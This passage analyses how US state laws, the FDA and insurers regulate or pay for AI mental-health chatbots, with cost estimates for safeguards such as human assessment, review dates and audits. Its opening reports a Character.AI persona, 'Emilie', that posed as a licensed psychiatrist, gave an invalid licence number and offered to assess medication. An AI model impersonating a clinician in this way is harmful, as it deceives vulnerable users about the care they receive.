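Pennsylvania used a much older kind of law, the ban on practising medicine without a licence. Its Department of State sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, under that ban in May 2026. An investigator posing as a patient had talked to a character called Emilie that presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave a licence number that the state says is invalid and offered to assess whether medication might help. The state asked a court to stop the company from presenting its characters as medical providers. As of the end of July, the case had been delayed and Character.AI had until 1 September to respond.

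The Texas attorney general opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether Character.AI and Meta had misled people by marketing chatbots as mental health tools. It relies on consumer protection law, which punishes deception rather than poor treatment.

A state that follows Pennsylvania can judge a chatbot by what it tells users, regardless of how it is labeled. Lopopolo argues that almost any state could copy this approach. But an insurer could avoid both kinds of case fairly easily by ensuring that its chatbot never claims to be a clinician. Its members might still lose their therapists, even though they would know that the replacement was software.

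### A "wellness" chatbot for members in Illinois

An insurer in Illinois can probably legally offer its members a chatbot "for everyday stress" if the developer makes no medical claims. The FDA would probably treat it as a wellness product, and Illinois exempts self-help products that don't claim to be therapy.

If a member with depression asks for a therapist and the insurer replies with a link to the chatbot and a promise that it will treat her depression, the insurer seems to be offering therapy through AI. Illinois forbids any company to do this, not only the chatbot's maker. A careful insurer would leave depression out of the message. The member may use the chatbot anyway if no therapist in her network has an opening.

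Illinois law would be more useful against a written chatbot-first rule. To defend such a rule, the plan would have to argue under parity law that the chatbot is a reasonable first treatment for depression, and under Illinois law that it isn't treatment at all. Even a plan that could get around one of the two laws would find it hard to argue both.

Critics say the wellness label makes these rules too easy to avoid. The app Earkick used to describe its cartoon panda as "Your empathetic AI counselor". It changed this to "chatbot for self care" in September 2025, as Newsday reported, and did not block users in Illinois. Zuckerman told the FDA's committee that the distinction between wellness and treatment is flawed because someone with mild symptoms can quickly be in crisis.

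Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots carry little risk and shouldn't face heavy new rules. Slingshot's app, Ash, repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. It is reasonable not to require a clinical trial for every app that helps people relax. But Slingshot had already blocked Ash users in Illinois, apparently because it worried that a product it presented to the FDA as a wellness app might count as therapy under state law.

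Utah's law partly addresses the problem of suppliers relabeling chatbots to avoid regulation. It applies if the supplier claims that the chatbot can help with a mental health condition or if a reasonable person would believe it can, so changing "counselor" to "self care" might not be enough to avoid it.

### A supervised AI service billed to Medicare

Unpacked would probably be illegal in Illinois. A licensed professional there can't let AI communicate directly with a client as part of therapy, and Unpacked does this in a 20-minute CBT session by phone. The AI is still talking directly to the client even if clinicians read the sessions afterwards or receive an alert during one. TEMPO doesn't override the state law, because the FDA has only agreed not to enforce its own requirements, and CMS requires organisations in ACCESS to follow state law.

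Because the law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, Limbic might be able to argue that the limits on how licensed professionals use AI don't apply to a service run by a psychiatrist. But the law also bans companies from offering therapy through AI, so this seems a risky basis for a business. It isn't clear whether Limbic offers Unpacked in Illinois.

A service like the one in the Swedish trial, where a psychologist checked each AI draft, would have a better chance of being legal in Illinois. The state lets AI draft recommendations and treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. It seems to allow AI that helps a therapist write, but it forbids AI that talks to the patient, even if a therapist reviews the conversation later. This protects patients from faulty replies but rules out most of the savings, because a therapist has to read every message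 before the patient receives it.

### A general chatbot that a plan recommends

The plan could instead suggest on its website that members with low mood try ChatGPT. This is the least regulated of the three cases, although the plan does not control the product and may never see how its members use it.

The FDA doesn't regulate the chatbot. Nevada's ban is aimed at AI built or marketed for mental health care, and Illinois would have to show that someone was offering therapy. OpenAI could fairly say it wasn't, so the health plan would be the better target, particularly if it recommended the chatbot to people who had asked for a therapist. Utah's reasonable-person test might apply to the chatbot itself, since members could reasonably believe that something their plan recommends for low mood will help with depression. OpenAI might then have duties in Utah because of a recommendation it never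 asked for, though a court might well refuse to impose them.

### Whether bans take help from people who have none

Bans may also take away the only help some people have, such as an uninsured man in Illinois who used Ash at night. Jacobson told Newsday that the traditional system is "failing folks" and that Illinois offers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. Illinois would still bar a company that ran a good trial from selling its chatbot as therapy, while a company with no evidence could sell a similar one as self-help. An insurer in Illinois would therefore have a legal reason to buy the chatbot with no evidence.

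Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, calls it "such a privileged position" to answer a shortage of therapists with a bot. He accepts that not everyone who feels sad needs therapy, but he thinks people with serious problems need a person. Mario Treto, whose department enforces the Illinois law, argues that therapy requires empathy and clinical judgment that AI can't yet replicate.

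The man can still use ChatGPT, so the ban does less harm than its critics suggest and offers less protection than its supporters hope. It may just move him from a product built for mental health to one that wasn't. There doesn't seem to be any published research on what users did after Ash blocked them.

The case for banning AI therapy is stronger when a payer is involved. A ban takes an option away from the uninsured man, but it may help a member whose plan covers therapy keep a therapist, because the plan can't replace the therapist with AI. The Illinois law covers both cases, since it applies to anyone who offers AI therapy, regardless of what care the patient would otherwise have had.

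### Federal attempts to override state law

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. An executive order in December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, but an order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to overturn it. Licensing laws for therapists may be harder to overturn than most, because states have regulated the health professions for more than a century.

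FDA authorisation wouldn't necessarily override state therapy licensing laws. Federal device law overrides state requirements mainly for products that have gone through premarket approval, and leaves states more room to regulate other devices. A therapy chatbot would more likely use the De Novo route, so its maker might get FDA authorisation for it to treat depression and still need Illinois to change its law.

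## Conditions that could be attached to payment

State insurance law mostly can't regulate the office worker's plan, but her employer can still write safeguards into its contract with the chatbot's supplier. Medicare, Medicaid and insurers can attach conditions to their own payments. There are quite a few proposals for these conditions, and nearly all of them would either cost money or make patients wait longer for help.

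### Frank's price and Barron's list

Richard Frank, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, makes the simplest proposal in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report. A payer would pay separately for chatbot sessions, at a fraction of the clinician's price, if the chatbot had been approved as safe and effective and the patient had first seen or spoken to a human clinician. Frank prefers a fixed reference price because nobody knows how many chatbots will pass a serious safety review, and if only a few do, their sellers could charge a lot for lack of competition. He also wants public payers to consider the social benefits of innovation, which is a reason not to set the fraction very low.

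Paying by the session could become expensive when the software is always available. Suppose a chatbot session costs a quarter of the therapist's rate, $25 instead of $100. If the office worker talks to her chatbot every evening for six weeks, her 42 sessions cost $1,050, slightly more than ten sessions with a therapist. Frank doesn't define a session, so a payer would need a cap or a flat price for a whole course of treatment.

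If "approved" means authorised by the FDA, a payer that followed Frank today would also have little to buy, because no generative AI chatbot for mental health seems to qualify yet. He requires human contact only at the start, which would not help a patient who gets worse weeks later.

Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist who contributed to the same report, proposes a "digital formulary", modelled on the lists of drugs that insurers cover. Each entry would link a tool to a clinical task that researchers had tested it on, such as teaching CBT exercises or flagging suicide risk, and payers would cover it only for that task. An insurer then couldn't cover a chatbot as a replacement for therapy sessions if it had been shown only to help patients with homework between them.

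The weak point is Barron's standard of proof, which would require a tool to do its job "better or more efficiently than standard care", with acceptable risks. A chatbot that worked somewhat less well than a therapist at a tenth of the price could arguably count as more efficient. The formulary would need a non-inferiority margin for any tool meant to replace a clinician, and each entry would have to list what the tool was compared with in its trial.

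Germany's app directory is the closest equivalent to Barron's list. Medicare has a cruder version, because its device codes at first covered only one FDA class, computerised behavioural therapy. AMCP (2025), an association of managed care pharmacists, had warned that this would exclude several products for mental health conditions. So somebody has to keep a formulary up to date, or it will exclude useful tools along with useless ones.

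Kacie Kelly, another contributor, gives the main reason to pay at all, which is that poorer patients will miss out on any apps that work if insurance and Medicaid don't cover them. She adds that AI must complement human care, not replace it.

### Who would accept payment, and on what terms

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) asks policymakers to broaden insurance coverage for AI tools that improve existing care. But it advises against using chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified clinician, and warns against using AI as an "excuse to disinvest" in the workforce. The advisory doesn't cover digital therapeutics that the FDA regulates, so it doesn't rule out the kind of product Frank has in mind. It leaves open whether AI can safely support patients on long waiting lists.

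A work group from one of the association's divisions takes a harder line, though it says its report is not association policy. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, argue that AI can't replace a therapist because it has nothing at stake in what happens to the patient, and that better technology won't change this. If they are right, no trial result could justify substitution, so their disagreement with Barron is not only about the evidence. But patients in stepped care trials recovered about as often with much less therapist time, which suggests that at least some of the work doesn't depend on a person with something at stake. It would also be hard to argue that a patient who recovered using software hadn't received real treatment.

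Psychiatrists are divided over AI. *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), the American Psychiatric Association's survey of its members, found that 40% said AI-assisted treatment was riskier than traditional approaches and 38% said AI would make professionals more effective. In an October 2025 letter, the association asked the FDA to shift liability from clinicians and health systems to developers (American Psychiatric Association, 2025).

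In a letter to Vermont legislators, AHIP (2026), the national association of health insurers, said health plans shouldn't be liable for "unknown factors" in technology they buy. It supports requiring developers to tell their customers how they validate and monitor an AI tool, but it opposes extra state AI laws for insurers. The letter is about AI in health care generally, so AHIP's position on therapy chatbots could differ. Developers know their models best, but insurers have less reason to investigate a tool if they aren't liable for what they don't know about it.

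Grow Therapy (2026) argues that AI is safest inside a care network where a licensed provider stays "in the driver's seat". That is sensible, but it also describes Grow's own business. Wysa, which sells a chatbot, calls it worrying that 39% of psychologists had patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves (Wysa's *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy* (2026)), though makers of specialised chatbots have an interest in warnings about general ones.

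The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a patient organisation, does not endorse AI for treating any condition at any age, according to its *FAQ* (2025). But in its poll of 2,046 adults, 12% said they were likely to use a chatbot for treatment or therapy within six months. NAMI is therefore working with John Torous's team on benchmarks that will compare how tools handle crises, how accurate they are and how respectfully they respond across cultures. A payer could use these benchmarks to reject the worst products, although a good reply in a test doesn't show that patients recover. For young people, The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* also says that AI must not replace real care.

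The Kaiser therapists' union is still seeking a contract promise that AI won't replace its members, and it says Kaiser has also proposed making layoffs easier, according to KQED. Kaiser says it has spent more than $2 billion since 2020 on expanding mental health facilities and networks, and now consistently meets California's rules on timely care. A separate group of Kaiser unions has already reached an agreement that gives workers input into decisions about AI (MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*). Input is weaker than a ban on replacement, but it could let therapists object before a new system is used with patients.

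### Seven conditions and their costs

Existing rules already contain parts of most of the safeguards a payer might want.

| Condition | Closest existing rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A human assessment first | Medicare's device codes require a diagnosis and a treatment plan | Wellness chatbots |
| A clinician on request, at no extra charge | Medicaid patients can refuse a cheaper substitute | Any promise of a prompt appointment |
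| A fixed date for review and moving up | NHS Talking Therapies scores patients at every session | A common deadline for moving up |
| No financial penalty for referral | Medicare's ordinary fees have none | ACCESS, which can cut payment for outside care |
| No chatbots in network counts | California's deadlines for therapist appointments | Supervised AI services, possibly |
| New tests after model updates | FDA rules on changes to authorised devices | General and wellness chatbots |
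| Public figures on dropout and harm | ACCESS will publish outcomes and count people who leave as failures | Separate figures for each |

Some states or insurers may have stricter rules, but no payer is known to apply all seven.

Frank, the FDA's advisory committee and the Kaiser union all want patients to have human contact first. Carolyn Staehle, a Kaiser therapist in San Francisco, says an online questionnaire is "not the same level of care" as an assessment by a licensed therapist (National Union of Healthcare Workers). At $100 for 45 minutes, full assessments for 1,000 patients would cost $100,000, twice as much as the chatbot at the hypothetical price of $50 per patient used earlier. Giving each patient a 15-minute call instead, like the ones Kaiser used to offer, would cost about $33,000. Both options would also use scarce clinician time. One patient's course of therapy takes as long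 as ten full assessments or 30 short calls.

A right to see a clinician at no extra charge can cancel a plan's savings from a chatbot, depending on how many copayments the plan waives. PHTI wants patients to have a route to a human provider when they need one, and Cooper and colleagues want them to have a real chance to decline AI. Suppose 100 patients start with the chatbot, half then ask for a therapist, and the plan waives the copayment for all ten sessions. The plan pays $55,000, slightly more than the $54,000 it would have paid if everyone had gone straight to therapy with the usual copayment. If it waives the copayment only for the first visit, it pays $34,300 and keeps most of the savings. Patients can still use that visit to ask a therapist whether they need more.

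The main evidence for a fixed review date comes from the stepped care trials. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a 15-minute call to each of the 642 who still needed a therapist after the chatbot would cost about $21,000. The plan would also pay for therapy for the extra patients who then started it, but it already covers that treatment.

Removing the ACCESS penalty for referrals looks cheap, since it would cost Medicare at most $8 per patient if 15% of patients had outside care. But a company could then enrol people, collect its fee and refer all of them elsewhere. A payer could prevent most of this by waiving the penalty only for patients who had missed their target at a review.

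A condition that chatbots not be counted as network providers would cost a plan nothing if it already has enough therapists. Otherwise, the plan may have to pay more to attract them. Matching the cash rate in SimplePractice's survey would add $40 a session, or $400 for a course of ten. The condition would help members most where therapists exist but refuse the plan's fees. In a county with no therapists, the plan would have to pay for video appointments.

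The American Psychiatric Association (2025) has the most detailed proposal for testing. In a November 2025 letter, it told the FDA that evaluation should begin within three months and continue as the underlying model changes. Developers would record what they changed and why, and an "emergency stop" would let them suspend a tool that began to behave in worrying ways. The American Psychological Association wants independent audits before release, followed by regular human checks of a sample of conversations. Agnew, Moore and colleagues would also require developers to give outside auditors access to their models.

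If two clinicians each spend five minutes on each of 500 test conversations, at $150 an hour, one round costs $12,500 and four rounds a year cost $50,000. That is $1 per user for a plan with 50,000 users, but $100 per user for an employer with 500, twice the price of the chatbot. Payers should probably share the tests, and they should avoid delaying an update that fixes a known danger.

Public reporting meets more resistance. AHIP opposes full public disclosure of detailed proprietary information, although counts of dropouts and suicide attempts wouldn't reveal how a model works. The psychiatrists want public summaries of how each device performs. Michaels (2026), in *PsiAN Update*, describes how a therapists' advocacy group objects to using engagement or satisfaction in place of clinical outcomes. That is also a fair criticism of Germany's performance-linked payments. If 280 of 1,000 patients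 stop early, calling each of them at $20 per call would cost $5,600. The reported outcomes would need adjusting for how ill patients were at the start, or companies would have a reason to turn away the people most likely to get worse.

### A rural patient with a four-month wait

A 52-year-old man in a rural county might have a PHQ-9 score of 14, no thoughts of self-harm, and a four-month wait for the nearest therapist in his network. His situation is fairly common. In 2021, 69% of rural counties had no psychiatric nurse practitioner, compared with 31% of urban ones, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Bridge the Mental Health Workforce Gap*.

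If a badly written assessment rule required the patient to see a therapist in person before using the chatbot, he would wait four months for both. A nurse or his family doctor could instead phone him this week, ask about suicide and earlier treatment, and book the therapist during the same call. He could then start using the chatbot, preferably with someone guiding him, since his score is above 10.

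At the six-week review he may be no better, and there may still be nobody nearby to treat him. A right to see a clinician will then help him little unless the plan also pays for one outside its network. Ten sessions at about $140 each would cost $1,400. If he pays his usual $460, the plan pays $940, which is $400 more than it would pay for a therapist in the network. That seems a reasonable price for ending a four-month wait, at least if a therapist can see him by video.

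The American Psychological Association warns that people in rural areas, like him, may also be more likely to become dependent on chatbots because they have so little other support. His plan would also have less reason to find him a clinician if it could count the chatbot as part of its network.

### A patient whose score rises from 12 to 19

The other patient passes her first assessment. She scores 12, has no thoughts of self-harm and is happy to try a chatbot. After three weeks she scores 15, and after six weeks 19, which is above NICE's threshold for more severe depression.

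Frank's condition doesn't help her, because a clinician would have had little reason to refuse her the chatbot at the start. The right to a therapist helps only if she uses it, and people often stop asking for things as their depression gets worse. A review at week six would catch the change, but would help only if someone then moved her to a therapist without waiting for her to ask. A weekly questionnaire could catch it sooner, and a clinician would have to call anyone whose score rises by five points or who reports thoughts of self-harm. If 9% of users got clearly worse, as in the self-guided app trial, 1,000 users would need about 90 calls, costing roughly $3,000.

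Her decline doesn't show that the chatbot harmed her, since about as many people got worse in that trial's control group as in its chatbot group. Published figures could show whether patients decline more often with one product than with another, but she needs more treatment whatever the cause.

A patient using a chatbot most needs her plan to keep a therapy appointment open. If the plan has reserved one for week six, she can see a therapist within days, or someone else can have the appointment if she recovers. An unused hour costs about $100. Without a reserved appointment, the clinician who calls her may be able to offer only a place on a waiting list and the same chatbot.
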